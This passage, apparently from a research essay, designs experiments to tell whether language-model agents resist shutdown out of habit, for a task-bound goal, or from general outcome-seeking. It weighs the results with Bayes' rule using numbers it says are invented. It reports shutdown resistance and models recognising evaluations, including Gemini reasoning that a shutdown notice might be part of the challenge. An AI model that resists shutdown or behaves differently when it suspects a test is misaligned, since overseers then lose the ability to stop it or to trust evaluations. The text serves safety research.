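| More valuable task | "Critical" success (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |
| New surface cues, same stakes | "The machine" for "yourself" (Palisade) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The experimenter could check for a narrow habit or a context-bound goal by moving the test from maths in a terminal to invoices in a web form. The shutdown instruction, its place in the prompt and the value of the work would stay the same. If the resistance disappears, the experimenter can restore the old cues one at a time to find out which mattered.

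To make the task worthless, a user could say before the shutdown notice that nobody needs the answers any more. In the control condition, the message would be about a different set of answers. To vary the task's value, experimenters could change the number of later jobs that depend on the answers, from one to ten. The shutdown instruction has to stay the same throughout, and it must leave some resistance to measure. With DeepMind's clearest wording, the agent would comply fully in every condition.

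To test Nanda's distinction directly, experimenters could add a condition where the notice states that the system has saved the work and another copy of the model will finish it after the shutdown. This would remove the reason to resist for a model that only protects its task, but wouldn't weaken the reason for one that protects itself. The experimenters would need to check that the model believes the promise, since a model that doubts it might still resist to protect its task.

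Each condition should also run on both a chat checkpoint and an agent checkpoint. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that such comparisons are feasible by measuring how often four pairs of open-weight models exploit loopholes in their instructions before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Low rates mean that these tests need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.6% (the overall rate on Terminal-Bench) to 1.8%, an experimenter needs about 1,270 independent runs in each condition. Biyani and colleagues had 500 runs for each combination of model, request and dataset, and these weren't independent because they came from only 50 sessions.

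### Combining two results

Suppose a model resists shutdown in the usual maths test. In new tests, it stops resisting when the task is worthless, and it keeps resisting when the surface cues change but the task is still wanted. Bayes' rule combines these results. If $D$ is stopping after devaluation and $C$ is persisting under new cues, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ is

$$P(H \mid D, C) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)\,P(C \mid H)}{\sum_{i} P(H_i)\,P(D \mid H_i)\,P(C \mid H_i)}.$$

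The formula assumes that the two results are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. The numbers in the table are invented, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.25.

| Hypothesis | Chance of stopping after devaluation | Chance of persisting under new cues | Product | Probability after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Broad habit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
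| Context-bound goal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| General outcome-seeking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The products add up to 0.89, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. None of the chances is 0 or 1, because an agent with a habit may stop for some unrelated reason and an outcome-seeker may overlook the message.

With the devaluation result alone, a context-bound goal and general outcome-seeking would each have a probability of 0.44. With the cue result alone, a broad habit and general outcome-seeking would each have a probability of 0.42. General outcome-seeking is the most probable explanation only because it predicts both results.

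The calculation goes wrong if something else could produce both results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model recognises the experiments as tests, and that it then stops after devaluation and persists under new cues whatever its usual disposition. It might take the shutdown as a puzzle to beat, and the remark that nobody needs the answers as a hint that the puzzle is over. Under narrow habit, the chance of seeing both results is then

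$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.505,$$

instead of 0.01. For the other hypotheses it is 0.54, 0.58 and 0.82, in the order of the table. The probability of general outcome-seeking falls from 0.72 to 0.34, and the other three have between 0.21 and 0.24 each.

Correcting each test separately and then multiplying would also be wrong. Under narrow habit, each result now has a probability of 0.55, so multiplying gives 0.30 for both. The correct probability of both is 0.505, because a narrowly habitual model that stops after devaluation has probably recognised the test, which makes the other result likely too. More tests with the same flaw don't help. If the experimenter ran the pair five times and got the same two results each time, the probability of general outcome-seeking would fall further, to 0.27, because a model that recognised every test would produce the same consistent results.

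### Recognising a test

This confound may be present in the shutdown experiments. The DeepMind team had a language model classify Gemini's reasoning in the trials where it failed to comply. When Gemini had no advance instruction about shutdown, it considered in 33% of those trials whether the notice might be part of the challenge. When it had been told it must comply, the figure was 89%, though there were far fewer failures. A model that reasons this way may well be pursuing the outcome of solving the puzzle it thinks it is in.

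Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing twelve models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use and asking which were which. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

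These figures depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and differences in which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

What models write about being tested isn't a reliable guide to whether they recognize a test, either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of six open-weight models to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, every probe had an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would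 mention a test (rank correlation below 0.19). So the low rate of explicit remarks in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiments (11 clear cases in 1,680 runs) doesn't show that the models took the tasks as real.

The size of recognition's effect on behaviour is less certain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing models' internal representations of being tested altered their safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. It cites another in which adding or removing written remarks about a test had at most small effects on answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The 50% in the example above is therefore a severe case, but nobody can yet replace it with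 a measured figure.

Realistic material reduces the problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Before the shutdown request, the average rating was 0.92 for SWE-bench, 0.97 for Terminal-Bench and 0.43 for the real conversations in SWE-chat. The request and the reply raised the SWE-chat average to 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave a separate set of real transcripts. The SWE-chat average was lower when the request came late in the session (0.74) than when it came early (0.85). However, the agent under test may notice signs that the judges did not.

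Even if a model can recognise a test, the tester can still compare the two versions if both are equally recognisable and recognition affects them equally. The tester can ask the model, in copies of the conversation from each version, whether it looks like a test. If the worthless task seems more test-like than the wanted one, that may explain a difference in resistance. Equal ratings are reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that recognises the test may still respond differently to the two messages, as in the puzzle example.

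With open-weight models, researchers can also try to weaken the internal signal of being tested and then repeat all the conditions. If resistance still falls when the task is worthless, recognising the test becomes a less likely explanation. This only works if the edit removes that recognition. Heidari and colleagues could make models mention tests more often by pushing activations towards the evaluation side, but pushing them the other way didn't consistently reduce such remarks, which were already rare.

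Comparing checkpoints requires measuring how readily each one recognizes a test. In the Olmo3 models that Heidari and colleagues tracked through training, the base model already separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened the separation. In the 32B model, the share of responses with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% after training for reasoning. If agentic training has a similar effect, an agent checkpoint could respond to a shutdown notice differently from the chat checkpoint because it suspects a test more often, even if the two have the same habits and goals.
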